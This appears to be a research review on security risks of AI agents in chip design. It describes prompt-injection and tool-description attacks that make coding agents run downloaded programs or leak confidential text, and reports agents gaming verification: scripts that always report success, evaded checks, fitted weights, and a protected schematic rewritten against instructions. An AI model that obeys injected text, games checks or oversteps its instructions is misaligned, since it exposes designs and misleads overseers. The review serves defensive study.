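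The models have also changed. On Cline and Windsurf, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 resisted every attempt even without the redesign. Xie and colleagues report these figures themselves, but the figures contradict their claim that agents without the redesign remain exposed whatever model they use. Xie and colleagues also conclude that the agent's design is the decisive defence. They're right that a company can't count on the model, because Gemini 3.1 Pro ran the command in every attempt on Cline, Windsurf and Trae.

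Ten failed attempts are also weak evidence of safety. An attack that works a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row.

A second model that screens commands helps only if the agent cannot override it. In a demonstration on the earlier release of Claude Code, a small guard model received only the command and correctly flagged it as an injection. The main model, which had also received the attacker's explanation, treated the warning as a false alarm and ran the command anyway. Two scanners that inspect connected tools did better, flagging the attack on all six agents, but the researchers had not tried to disguise the attack.

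*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) reports similarly uneven protection across seven programs that use MCP. Claude Desktop had strong safeguards, while Cursor was highly susceptible to several kinds of malicious tool. Findings about a named product will probably soon be out of date, given how much Cursor's results changed between releases in the tests by Xie and colleagues.

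Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Lie*, tried a simpler attack that needs no malicious tool. Developers often write skill files in a format that allows comments, which don't appear on the formatted page but are in the raw text the model receives. The researchers added such a comment to a harmless skill file and asked two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air, to format some code. Both proposed actions from the comment, such as listing the computer's environment variables, which often contain passwords. Neither did so with the clean file, or when given a short warning to treat skill files as untrusted.

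This experiment gives one yes-or-no result for each model and condition, so it doesn't measure how often the attack works. The researchers also counted the attack as a success if the model only named a risky tool. Still, what a reviewer sees differs from what the model reads, and this would be true for any design agent that writes its scripts from skill files.

### Do the results carry over to chip design?

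The attacks would probably work at least sometimes on agents that run EDA tools, because these agents use the same kinds of model and the same interfaces as those in the attack experiments. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, Yoshioka (2026) had unmodified general-purpose coding agents design a circuit by running EDA tools from the command line. *AutoEDA* (2025) connects an agent to its tools through MCP servers.

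A design house might nevertheless see lower success rates than those published. The attack by Xie and colleagues requires a connection to the attacker's tool, and a cautious company might run only its own connectors. Xie and colleagues cite a survey of 67,057 public connectors (MCP servers) that found 212 open to takeover through their maintainers and 304 through redirection, together less than 1%. An attacker can also upload a new connector, however. Once connected, the attack downloads a program, and that download should fail on a design server with no internet access.

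The rates could also be too low. A command that downloads and runs a stranger's program is conspicuous, and newer models seem to have learned to refuse it. A timing exception is less noticeable because it is an ordinary line in a constraint file and needs no internet connection. None of these experiments shows whether a model that refuses the download would also question the exception, so the zeros in the table can't be assumed to apply to constraint files. A better test would plant false comments in a purchased block and count how often the agent acts on them.

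### Passing the check without doing the task

An agent might add the same timing exception without being misled, because doing so clears the report. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the system's designers didn't intend. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) summarises earlier findings that coding models overwrote tests, deleted assertions, altered scoring functions or ended a program early to get a pass. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) adds that an agent may look up the original fix instead of working one out.

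*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an example from the development of a family of open language models. An agent had to build programming exercises and the scripts that grade them, and in early runs it often wrote a script that simply reported success. The developers added automatic checks for known tricks, but agents evaded them with inline scripts and custom commands. The developers then had a language model read each script and its execution record, and check that the script gave different results before and after the repair. Basu and colleagues similarly proposed planting a deliberate error to see whether a verification tool reports it.

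The clearest case from circuit design comes from Yoshioka. Three agents using Claude Sonnet 5.5 each designed an analog-to-digital converter, which turns a voltage into a number. A supervising agent recomputed their results from the raw data and reran the layout checks. Each design had to reach a signal quality of 60 decibels in simulation after layout, and one stalled at 59.9.

Just before the deadline, a helper agent with a stronger model reported a pass for this design at 61.8 decibels. It had changed how much each output bit counted towards the result, choosing the new weights after seeing the test results. A real chip could not obtain those weights without calibration, so the supervisor rejected the claim.

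Some of the study's false passes involved no trick. Another agent reported 67.0 decibels because the tool that extracts unwanted electrical effects from the layout had simplified some of them. With a more accurate extraction, the figure was 57.7. In a third case, a logic block passed the comparison between layout and schematic even though some of its connections were missing. Yoshioka concludes that agents follow the checks they are given extremely faithfully and do nothing about what those checks miss. The study is small, with one design agent per condition, and it gives no count of how often false passes occurred.

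For digital circuits, there is a warning but no documented case of an agent being misled or overstepping. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent based on GPT-5.3 that was allowed to revise RTL code and test programs until they passed. It solved every benchmark problem except one that the researchers consider faulty. On a set of code-completion problems, it had solved 3.2% after the first round and needed 82 rounds to reach 100%.

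While it worked, the agent could read the simulator's messages and failure traces from the same tests it had to pass to finish. If it were designing the 64-bit adder, it could add a special case for each pair of numbers that failed. The adder would then pass the tests but still be wrong for other numbers. Yu and colleagues say that their agent could have fitted its code to the visible tests in this way, and that existing benchmarks generally can't detect it. They recommend keeping some tests hidden until the final score. Until someone does this, the 100% shows that the agent can satisfy the tests but not how many of the circuits are correct.

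Formal verification has a similar weakness, because a property can hold for a trivial reason (*Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, 2026). For example, "every request gets an answer within two cycles" is true of a circuit in which no request can ever occur. An agent may write such a property by mistake or because it is easy to prove, and the resulting proof is valid but gives no evidence that the circuit behaves as intended.

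### Agents that go beyond their instructions

In another part of his study, Yoshioka gave two open models six tasks with commercial design tools. One of the models, MiniMax M3, failed the layout tasks and in one case rewrote a schematic despite instructions not to change it. Changing the schematic is one way to make a layout pass the layout-versus-schematic check, although the study doesn't establish that this was why the agent did it. The test program compared protected files before and after each run and counted any change as a failure.

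This case shows that an instruction alone may not keep an agent within its task, though a single case can't show how often this happens. An agent with access to the constraint file, the test scripts and the company network might use any of them if that helps it reach its goal.

### Is the model itself an adversary?

An agent can do much of what a dishonest employee could, because it reads confidential files, runs tools and edits the design. It is harder to say what goals, if any, the agent has, so people can reasonably disagree about whether a threat model should list it as an adversary.

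The main reason to list the model as an adversary is that doing so leads to better defences. If engineers assume that the agent is merely clumsy, they may rely on an instruction in the prompt or on a test script that the agent can edit. The agents in *K2-Horizon* found ways around the developers' first checks, and it makes little difference to the developers whether the agents were malicious. Assuming an adversary also makes the engineers' task easier, because they can list what the agent's permissions allow but can't predict what it will be inclined to do.

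The argument against treating the agent as a possible saboteur is that the evidence shows agents pursuing a score or a task that someone gave them. No model in these cases sabotaged a chip for reasons of its own. An agent trying to get a clean timing report has no use for a hardware Trojan. If engineers assume that it might plant one anyway and hide it, they have to suspect every line it writes, which leaves little reason to use it. They might also pay less attention to dishonest suppliers and employees, whose motives are much easier to understand.

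On the present evidence, it makes more sense to list the model as an untrusted component that has an insider's access and may exploit any weakness in the checks it has to pass. This covers every failure described above without assuming that the model has a secret plan. A company that makes chips for weapons might still want to list deliberate sabotage by the model as a threat, even if the probability is low, because the harm would be so great.

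The choice affects whether one AI model can check another. Yoshioka's supervisor, itself an AI agent, rejected the helper's false pass. Such a supervisor is valuable against mistakes and shortcuts, especially when it works from raw data rather than the other agent's report. But if the danger is a hostile model, the supervisor might be hostile too, particularly if both agents run on the same model. A company that takes this possibility seriously would need at least one check that involves no AI model and that the agents can't modify.

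## Can the tool leak the designs it is given?

An AI design tool can do harm by disclosing a confidential design, even if it doesn't alter the design. A model may reproduce designs from its training data, a hosted service may store or expose the files engineers send it, and an agent may send what it has read to an outside program. Researchers have demonstrated leaks from fine-tuned models and from agents, although none of the agents was designing a chip.

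### What is there to steal?

| Material | What it gives away | Who wants it kept secret |
|---|---|---|
| RTL code | How a circuit works, in a form a rival could reuse or modify | The design house, or the supplier of a purchased block |
| Netlist | The same circuit as gates, which is harder to read but closer to manufacture | The design house or the supplier |
| Process data | How a factory's transistors behave and what shapes it can print | The factory |
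| Constraints and scripts | Target speed, power budget and the paths that are hard to get right | The design house |
| Keys | Access to encrypted blocks, test modes or firmware signing | The design house, its suppliers and its customers |
| Bug records | Known flaws, some of them in chips already on sale | The design house and everyone who uses the chips |

Bug records are easy to overlook. A company often can't patch a flaw in silicon, so a list of known flaws may stay useful to an attacker for as long as the chips are in use. Several of the other secrets belong to third parties. For example, a design house may have a factory's permission to use its process data, but not to share that data with an AI provider.

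### Encryption was the older answer

A supplier who sells a circuit block wants the customer to use it without reading it. IEEE 1735, the industry's standard for this, explicitly treats the customer as a possible thief. The supplier encrypts the code with a fresh key, then encrypts that key separately for each vendor whose tools should be able to open the block. Each vendor's tool contains a private key that decrypts that vendor's copy of the key, so the tool can decrypt the block in memory and simulate or synthesise it while showing the engineer only what the supplier permits.

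Chhotaray, Nahiyan and colleagues found mistakes in the cryptography of the IEEE P1735 standard, which they describe in *Standardizing Bad Cryptographic Practice* (2017). The standard doesn't protect encrypted code against alteration, so an attacker can give a tool altered versions and work out the contents from its responses. In the worst cases, the researchers could recover the entire source text. The CERT Coordination Center published a warning that November, *IEEE P1735 implementations may have weak cryptographic protections* (2017). SecurityWeek lists other consequences, including that an attacker could put a hardware Trojan into an encrypted block without the owner's knowledge, or turn a refused licence into a granted one.

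According to *How Not to Protect Your IP* (Speith, Schweins and colleagues, 2021), better cryptography would not have solved the problem, because the private keys can be extracted from the tools. The researchers recovered 13 keys from six vendors' products. Intel's Quartus Prime and Cadence's Xcelium took about an hour each, Lattice's Radiant three hours, Siemens's ModelSim three days, Microsemi's Libero a week and Xilinx's Vivado two weeks. A master's student and a doctoral student did the reverse engineering, and an experienced cryptographer helped with the keys that vendors had disguised mathematically. Most blocks support several vendors' tools, so one badly protected key can expose a block even if the other vendors protect theirs well.

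All six vendors acknowledged the findings and had made or were working on improvements. But the tool runs on the customer's computer, and the readable code has to be in that computer's memory while the tool works on it. The standard addressed this partly by encouraging vendors to forbid reverse engineering in their licences. IEEE (2023) lists an edition of the standard published in November 2023. A revision can repair the cryptography, but Speith and colleagues' objection applies to any scheme in which the tool decrypts the block on a machine the attacker controls.

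AI tools add a simpler way around the encryption. A language model can't help debug code it can't read, so an engineer who wants its help has to supply the code unencrypted. Copies may then exist in the request, the provider's records and, if someone trains the model on them, the model's weights.

### Models that memorise their training designs

A model is trained to predict the next piece of its training text, and sometimes the easiest way to do this is to memorise the text. A model fine-tuned on a company's own designs may therefore reveal them to an employee on an unrelated project or, if the company sells access to the model, to a customer.

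*VeriLeaky* (2025) tested this with 703 in-house modules, developed over years of research that had led to several manufactured chips. The researchers added the modules to a public set of Verilog examples, fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on the mixture, and compared the model's output with the originals in two ways. Structural comparison looks at how the code is built, so it can find a copy with renamed signals. Formal equivalence checking, with Synopsys's Formality, can find a copy that has been completely rewritten but behaves identically.

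The model did leak designs. *CircuitGuard* (Mashnoor, Akyash and colleagues, 2025) gives 46.5% as the highest similarity, not the typical one. Knechtel and colleagues say that the fine-tuned models could "flawlessly regenerate" cryptographic accelerators. These statements can both be true if the models reproduce a few modules in full but not most, but a company would need to know how many.

*VeriLeaky* also lacks a comparison with a model that never saw the designs. This comparison is important because two models, like two engineers who have never met, will write rather similar 64-bit adders. *SALAD* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) includes one for 703 in-house designs, using a different measure. It reports how much of the original text reappears in the right order in the model's answer. The model trained on the designs scored 45.1% and a model trained only on public code scored 37.9%,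 so most of the overlap was ordinary resemblance.

The leak can still be harmful, because an average can hide one module that the model reproduces in full, and that may be the module that matters. Wang and colleagues also measured the model's familiarity with the designs, using the probability it gave to their least predictable words. This score rose from 53% to 80%, so the model had learned a good deal that it didn't usually reproduce, and a better prompt might extract more of it.

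One such prompt is the interface declaration, the lines of Verilog that name a module's inputs and outputs. Suppliers often publish these lines so that customers can connect the block. According to Knechtel and colleagues, *VeriLeaky* tested different prompts and found that including these lines can make leakage considerably worse when measured by equivalence checking. The declaration may lead the model to reproduce more of the original design, or it may only make the output comparable, because an equivalence checker has to match up the inputs and outputs of two circuits before it can compare them. In the second case, the model was leaking just as much without the declaration, but the test did not detect it. An attacker who has the published declaration benefits in both cases.

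*VeriLeaky* tested one defence, locking the designs before training on them. Logic locking adds gates that depend on a secret key, and the circuit works properly only with the right key. A locked design is therefore less useful to someone who extracts it from the model. Locking reduced the leakage but did not stop it, and it also made the model worse at writing Verilog. This makes it a poor choice for a company that trains on its own designs to get a better model. Attackers have also broken several locking schemes, so locking may not protect a design that leaks.

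### Can a model forget a design?

If a company discovers that it has trained on something it shouldn't have, the obvious remedy is to train the model again without it. This is expensive, and machine unlearning is an attempt to remove the material from the finished model. In general terms, the company continues training with a different goal:

quantity to minimise = error on the data to keep − λ × error on the data to forget

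A larger λ makes the forgetting more aggressive. Wang and colleagues tested six methods on Llama 3.1-8B. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the unwanted designs, and gradient difference does the same while still training on the others. Preference optimisation teaches the model to give some other answer. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) only marks the unwanted designs as bad answers, and SimNPO is a simpler version of it. RMU pushes the model's internal representation of the unwanted designs towards random values.

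They used these methods to remove the 703 in-house designs, 1,134 public designs whose owners might withdraw consent, 835 designs with malicious payloads, and two sets of benchmark problems. The table shows the results for the in-house designs after three passes of unlearning. A high memorisation score means the model still shows signs of having been trained on the designs. The last column comes from a separate experiment, which tested the models on one benchmark after unlearning another.

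| Model | Text overlap with in-house designs | Memorisation score | VerilogEval pass@1 score (separate experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the material | 45.1% | 89.1% | 43 |
| Never trained on it | 37.9% | 74.6% | 38 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.7% | 59.0% | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.5% | 0.4% | 14 |
| Preference optimisation | Under 2% | 76.8% | 23 |
| NPO | 15.0% | 11.8% | 33 |
| SimNPO | 0.8% | 36.4% | 32 |
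| RMU | 7.0% | 2.3% | 35 |

Wang and colleagues recommend gradient difference for the strongest protection of in-house designs, but its overlap of 0.5% is suspiciously low. A model that never saw the designs still scores 37.9%, because it answers the same requests with plausible Verilog. A model that scores 0.5% is probably not writing anything like a circuit. This would keep the designs secret, but an engineer who wanted a similar circuit would get nothing useful, and an outsider who noticed the gap could guess what the company had removed.

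When Wang and colleagues instead look for the model that most resembles one never trained on the in-house designs, they choose NPO after a single pass, with an overlap of 36.2%. Resemblance to such a model seems the better test of forgetting, but NPO did badly in part of the code-quality experiment. When it was used to make a model forget VerilogEval, the model's first answers solved none of the problems in the other benchmark, RTLLM. RMU scored 11 on that test, compared with 9 for a clean model.

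The claim that unlearning preserves quality therefore rests on quality scores for models that had forgotten benchmark problems. Wang and colleagues publish no such scores for the models that had forgotten the in-house designs. Nor do they report trying to recover the forgotten designs, for example by training the models briefly on related circuits or by asking for the same design in many different ways. SimNPO's memorisation score for the in-house designs fell to 2.5% but rose again to 36.4% with further training. Wang and colleagues call this a recovery risk and advise caution. In a later survey, Knechtel and colleagues say that methods like SimNPO can "surgically scrub" sensitive designs, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

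*CircuitGuard* scales down some of a model's internal features as it writes, without changing its weights. Mashnoor and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 modules, 300 of which they had marked as proprietary, and found 275 features that responded differently to the marked modules than to 100 modules the model had never seen. The defence multiplies each of these features by 1 − α, so setting α to 0 leaves them unchanged and setting it to 1 switches them off. This reduced the output's similarity to the marked designs by up to 80%.

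All the designs came from public sources, so the original Llama model may have been trained on some of them before the experiment. The marked modules were of particular kinds, such as cryptographic cores and accelerators, so some of the 275 features might represent cryptography in general. If so, the defence would suppress the subject as well as the memory of particular designs. The weights still contain whatever the model memorised, so anyone who obtains them can run the model without the defence.

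### What a hosted service receives

In the spring of 2023, Korean media reported that staff in Samsung's semiconductor business had given ChatGPT confidential material three times within weeks of being allowed to use it. Two employees had pasted in source code for software that handles measurement data and identifies defective equipment, and a third had submitted the text of a recorded meeting. In May, Samsung barred staff from using such services on company devices, reportedly because it could not easily retrieve or delete text held on outside servers.

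No attacker was involved; the employees wanted help with their work, and the service did what they asked. The reports establish that confidential text left the company, but not that a competitor obtained it, and the code was for factory software rather than a circuit. The incidents are still the best-known example of a chip company losing control of its data through an AI service. Those employees pasted in one text at a time, whereas an agent sends far more, and a long layout job can give the provider a large part of the design without anyone deciding to share it.

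Whether a design stays private after it reaches the provider depends on the provider's security and on the law. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database containing users' chat histories open to the internet. The law can also prevent a provider from keeping a promise to delete data. A few months after Wiz's discovery, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect its enterprise customers, and the obligation ended later that year.

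### Agents that pass on what they have read

An agent can also leak designs to a third party that has no dealings with the company or the model's provider. Xie and colleagues' attack used a malicious connected tool to make coding agents run a program. In the attacks considered here, the agent only has to include confidential text in an ordinary request to a tool.

*Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the user has connected the agent to a server run by the attacker, alongside the servers needed for the job. A misleading tool description causes the agent to make one extra call after finishing the real work. This call sends the attacker the user's request, the last server's name and response, and the agent's answer. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B with five servers, for GitHub, maps, payments, market data and web browsing.

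In the 18 combinations of model and server that worked properly, the attack succeeded in 63% to 100% of runs. When the agent made the call, the text it sent was 77% to 96% accurate. In 16 of the combinations, the task completion rate changed by less than seven percentage points, so an engineer who judged the agent by its results would have little reason to suspect anything. The GitHub case is the closest to chip design, because companies keep RTL code in repositories too.

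These rates are surprisingly high, given that Xie and colleagues seldom succeeded when they put their whole attack in a tool's description. The most likely explanation is that they asked the model to download an unknown program, which is conspicuous, whereas a logging call looks like routine administration. If so, a model's refusal to run strange programs is weak evidence that it will keep a design secret. Newer agents that hide tool descriptions at first may resist both attacks better, but Hu and colleagues didn't test the releases that Xie and colleagues found safer.

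Three defences still left the attack's success rate above 55% for GPT-4o with GitHub. A detector of hidden instructions flagged 86% of harmless descriptions, so an engineer would soon turn it off.

*ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that is even harder to screen for. Jia and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write names and descriptions for a malicious tool, with simulated users to test which ones worked. The resulting descriptions make the tool appear to need the user's request, the conversation so far or the list of installed tools to work correctly, so they don't have to order the agent to reveal anything. Jia and colleagues report that the attack stayed highly effective when the victim's agent used a different model from the one in training, and that existing detectors were insufficient against it. Models given extra training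 to resist such tools often became worse at choosing legitimate ones.

File permissions don't prevent this attack because the tool never opens a file. It receives text from the agent, which has already read it legitimately. The attack still has to send the text outside the company, so it should fail on a design network that blocks connections to unknown servers.

The outside tool doesn't have to be malicious. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls only a document, which falsely claims that a tool needs certain confidential details. In chip design, the document could be a supplier's support guide that says every fault report must include the surrounding RTL code. The researchers gave two DeepSeek and three Claude configurations an invented customer's age, gender, income and occupation, and asked them to make a request to a product-offer tool. They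 varied how forcefully the document was worded and how strictly the agent's instructions protected the details.

Across 120 trials, the models disclosed protected details in 20.8% to 75.0% of cases, depending on the configuration. These rates somewhat overstate how often the models broke a restriction, because a quarter of the trials used the weakest policy, which set no explicit restriction. Under the policies that did set one, the models broke it in 40 of 90 trials. With the strictest wording, both DeepSeek configurations disclosed nothing, but the Claude configurations still disclosed something in 8 of 18 trials. Dong and colleagues tested each model only once on each combination, so the differences between models are rough. They also recorded only what the models proposed to send, and no data left the test computer.

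None of the three studies tested an agent that runs EDA tools, but the weakness they all show is general, because an agent's permissions usually determine which tools it may call, not what information it may include in the call. Dong and colleagues propose a separate program that checks each piece of information against its purpose and destination before the call goes out. A chip company could do this with fairly crude rules, such as blocking anything from a factory's process files from going to an outside tool. Such a rule works only if the program can trace where the text came from, which gets difficult once the agent has summarised it.

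### Which protections are worth having?

Running the model locally is the most effective single measure against leaks through a provider. It doesn't prevent memorisation or stop an agent from sending text to a connected tool, so the company also needs to restrict network access. It also limits the company to models whose makers allow local use, which may not be the best available.

Keeping projects separate is harder with a fine-tuned model than with files. A file server can block engineers who aren't on a project, but a model trained on ten projects can't reliably be limited to answering from three of them. A company that works for competing customers would need either to fine-tune a separate model for each customer, or to fine-tune only on material that everyone may see and keep confidential designs in a retrieval store that checks the engineer's permissions before passing anything to the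 model. Deleting a file from the store is also simpler and more certain than removing a design from a model with any of the six unlearning methods. However, the permission check doesn't prevent the agent from misusing what it has retrieved.

Contracts matter most when the model belongs to someone else. A clause that forbids training on customer data should prevent the provider's future models from memorising it, if the provider obeys the clause, but it doesn't prevent storage or a break-in. Limits on how long the provider keeps the data reduce what an intruder could find. The customer has few ways to check either promise. If the provider's next model writes something similar to the company's adder, that is almost no evidence of a breach, because the output of a model that never saw the in-house designs already overlapped with them so much. The company could plant a few distinctive but worthless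 modules among the files it sends, and later prompt the provider's models to produce them. If a model reproduced one, that would be strong evidence of a breach, but failure to reproduce any wouldn't rule out training on them.

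## Would later checks catch what a compromised tool does?

Every chip design goes through simulation, formal checks and sign-off before manufacture, whether a person or a tool wrote it. This is the main objection to threat modelling the tool at all, and vendors use the same argument when they describe their agents. Tom's Hardware describes a loop in which an established engine such as Xcelium, Jasper or Calibre checks each of the model's proposals. Anand Thiruvengadam of Synopsys says that "the crucial approval checkpoints are still going to be human-driven."

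A stronger version of the argument starts from the fact that chip companies spend so much on verification because they have never trusted engineers to write correct RTL. An equivalence checker gives the same answer whether a careful engineer, a buggy program or a saboteur produced the netlist. If a compromised model can harm the chip only through the files it writes, a company could check those files thoroughly and ignore how the model was trained and what it has read. This would also protect the company against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

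But a check is only as good as what it compares the design with. One example is the hardware Trojan in the 64-bit adder, which flips one bit of the sum whenever the first number has a particular value.

| Check | What it compares the design with | What it can miss | Would it find the adder's Trojan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Expected results for chosen inputs | Inputs nobody tried and outputs nobody compared | Almost never with random inputs |
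| Equivalence checking | Another description of the same circuit | Anything that is in both descriptions | Yes, if the Trojan entered after the RTL code |
| Property checking | Statements about what the circuit must do | Behaviour that no statement covers | Yes, if someone stated that the sum must be right |
| Trojan detector | Patterns typical of known Trojans | Trojans unlike the known ones | Possibly |
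| Human review | The engineer's understanding of the design | Whatever the engineer doesn't read or recognise | Possibly in RTL code, hardly ever in a netlist |

### Simulation

The chance that at least one of N random tests hits the Trojan's trigger value is

1 − (1 − 1/2^64)^N ≈ N/2^64

as long as N is much smaller than 2^64. A trillion tests therefore have about a 1 in 18 million chance of exposing the Trojan. If a company somehow had enough computers to overcome these odds, the attacker could require two particular values in a row, and the chance would fall to about N/2^128.

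Besides running random tests, engineers try special cases such as zero and the largest possible number, so an attacker would avoid those values. They also measure code coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. If the Trojan is an "if" statement in the RTL code, the coverage report will show a branch that never ran. This gives engineers a much better chance of finding it than the formula suggests, but only if someone investigates the branch instead of dismissing it as a harmless corner case.

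Tests can also miss a flaw that they exercise. In *Verify the Verifier*, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) used a language model to insert 564 single-line bugs into four blocks of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. Of these, 241 passed every test, including 68 that changed the block's outputs during the tests. Many of the others that passed were duplicates, made no difference to the circuit or never took effect during the tests, and the researchers set some aside for technical reasons.

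A test program can miss a bug because it compares only what it was written to compare. For example, a bug that alters the period of OpenTitan's pulse generator never causes an error, because the test program ignores pulses with an unexpected period. The researchers left out some shared tests and ran the rest with one random seed each, so OpenTitan's full set of tests might catch a few of the 68 bugs. Still, OpenTitan is a mature project, and the researchers used its public test programs unchanged.

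They also built a system to find such bugs. A language model reads the specification and a complete record of the block's signals during the passing tests, and reports anything that looks inconsistent. The system then turns these reports into formal properties and checks them. It confirmed 41 of the 68 bugs as violations of the specification. This is a good result for bugs, but the method can't find a Trojan that stays dormant during the tests, such as one triggered by a single value in 2^64, because the record contains nothing unusual. The researchers excluded bugs that never took effect during the tests for the same reason.

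### Equivalence checking needs a trusted original

Equivalence checking considers every possible input, so a rare trigger doesn't hide a Trojan from it. If a synthesis tool adds a Trojan while translating clean RTL code into a netlist, the checker will find an input for which the two differ. For this reason, Basu and colleagues found logic synthesis a poor place for an attack.

*NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) shows that checking a module's equivalence to the original can be much stricter than simulation. The researchers took designs from Tiny Tapeout, an educational programme that manufactures small circuits, removed one module from each and asked language models to rewrite it from the surrounding code. For three models, code with valid syntax passed the projects' own simulation tests 95% to 97% of the time. But the best model, Qwen3-Coder, produced a module equivalent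 to the original in only 23% of all cases, or 27% of those with valid syntax.

The gap is partly due to weak tests. The typical project's tests exercised about 67% of the code and contained a single check of the result, and a commercial team would do much better. The task was also unusually hard because the models had to guess what the missing module did without a specification. The equivalence checker was imperfect too. Before the experiment, Ghorab and colleagues had it compare each original module with itself, and kept only the 1,114 of 3,062 tasks in which this worked. It may therefore have rejected some correct answers that were too difficult for it to prove. Ghorab and colleagues also acknowledge that the check can miss flaws that take more than 30 clock cycles to appear, which a patient attacker could exploit.

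A more basic limit is that equivalence checking needs an original to compare with, which Ghorab and colleagues had. In an ordinary design flow, the RTL code comes from an English specification, and no program can prove that a circuit is equivalent to English text. If an AI assistant writes a Trojan into the RTL code, later equivalence checks will not catch it, because they only check that the netlist matches that code.

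This reference problem existed before AI, since human engineers also write RTL code from English. Language models now do this work, which is the only step in the flow that doesn't start from a formal description. *CAD-Base* found the same weakness in conventional high-level synthesis, but there engineers at least had a C program to compare the RTL code with.

The problem is much less serious for some circuits. An engineer can write a trusted reference for an adder in one line because arithmetic defines exactly what it should do, but there is no such definition for a circuit that decides which of several processors may use a memory, and in what order. If an agent only speeds up existing code without changing its behaviour, the old version can serve as the reference, provided the company trusts it and the agent can't edit it.

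An English specification can also be wrong. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues ran their system on the four OpenTitan blocks before anyone had inserted a bug, and it reported nine inconsistencies, all of them real contradictions between OpenTitan's documentation and its code. For example, the documentation says that switching off a channel of the pattern generator resets it, but in the code the channel stays active until its pattern is complete. An engineer who finds a mismatch therefore has to work out whether the documentation or the code is wrong.

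Language models also misread correct specifications. *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) analyses 306 faulty designs and concludes that larger models and more training on RTL code reduce coding mistakes. The main remaining obstacle is misunderstanding what the circuit should do. Later equivalence checks can't detect such a misunderstanding because every subsequent version of the design will reproduce it.

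### Property checking and common-cause failure

Property checking tests the circuit against individual statements about it, instead of against the missing original. A formal tool that tries to prove "the sum always equals the first number plus the second" would find the adder's Trojan, however rare its trigger. If the circuit added correctly but also copied its inputs to somewhere an attacker can read them, the tool would miss this unless another property ruled it out. Engineers usually write properties for what a circuit must do, and listing everything it must not do is much harder.

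AI models can write these properties, but Hasan and colleagues point out that they are useful only if they compile, run correctly and meaningfully constrain the design. In the OpenTitan experiment, properties written from the specification and signal names alone detected 11 of the 68 bugs, compared with 41 for the full system. Of the full system's 167 properties, 86 also failed on the original design, so they were false alarms. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues could discard these automatically because they had the original. They note that a real project has no bug-free version, so an engineer would have to judge each failure.

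Now suppose that one model writes the adder, the properties and the tests. If it misunderstands the specification, it may make the same mistake in all three, and every check will pass. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It matters because

chance of an undetected flaw = chance that the design is flawed × chance that the checks miss the flaw

Suppose 10% of designs are flawed and independent checks miss 10% of the flaws. Then 1% of designs will have an undetected flaw. If the checks repeat the model's mistakes, the share of flaws they miss rises towards 100%, and the share of designs with an undetected flaw rises towards 10%.

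*LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) illustrates this with a one-bit adder whose carry should be `(a & b) | (b & cin) | (a & cin)`. The engineer mistakenly wrote `(a & b) | ((b & cin) & (a & cin))`, which simplifies to `a & b`, so the circuit loses the carry in two of the eight possible cases, when `cin` is 1 and exactly one of `a` and `b` is 1. A language model that writes properties from this code may treat the faulty formula as the intended one. In the experiment, only 5 of the model's 14 properties held for the correct adder. An engineer who trusted the other nine could reject a good circuit.

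Some errors in AI-written tests are independent of errors in the design. In an example from *VHDLSuite* (2026), one model wrote both a circuit and its test program. The test program contained a wrong expected value, which the model corrected only in the fourth version. An independent error like this usually makes the design and the test disagree, so someone investigates, whereas an error shared by both produces no disagreement.

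One remedy is to keep the checks separate from the design. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that writes its tests from the specification alone, without seeing the RTL code. This prevents the tests from copying errors in the code, but a model can still misread the same sentence of the specification when it writes the code and again when it writes the tests. According to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026), properties written before the RTL code are more independent but harder to connect to particular signals and clock cycles. *Spec2Assertion* (2025) says that properties written without the code are often superficial or too general. *AssertMiner* (2025) describes a compromise in which the model sees how the modules fit together but not their implementation details.

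A Trojan from a backdoored model is harder to catch than an ordinary model's mistakes. If the attacker's trigger is a word in the specification, that word is still there when the model writes the tests, and the attacker could have also trained the model to write tests that miss the Trojan. None of the studies above tests this, but it follows from how the triggers work. It would be better for a different model to write the tests, ideally one with a different base model and training data. In the OpenTitan experiment, GPT-4o-mini inserted the bugs and Claude Opus 5.5 looked for them, so the results don't show how well a model finds its own mistakes.

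### Can a detector recognise a Trojan without a reference?

A Trojan detector doesn't need an original to compare against, because it looks for features that Trojans tend to share. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the best results. It uses a language model trained on RTL code to turn each module, and each line, into a list of numbers, which a second program classifies as clean or malicious. The best versions had an F1 score of 0.99 for modules, out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of Trojans found.

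The data make this result less impressive than it sounds. Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 add four kinds of Trojan to about 4,000 clean designs, producing more than 17,000 malicious versions. About 80% of the modules were therefore malicious. They trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest. A detector that labelled every module malicious would have had an F1 score of 0.89, and one of the older detectors in the comparison scored 0.88.

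Real designs contain few Trojans, if any, so false alarms matter much more than they did in the test. The published scores imply that the detector wrongly flags about 4% of clean modules. In a chip with 1,000 modules and one Trojan, engineers would have to examine about 40 false alarms to find it. That may be acceptable for a security chip, but an alarm would be weak evidence that any particular module contains a Trojan.

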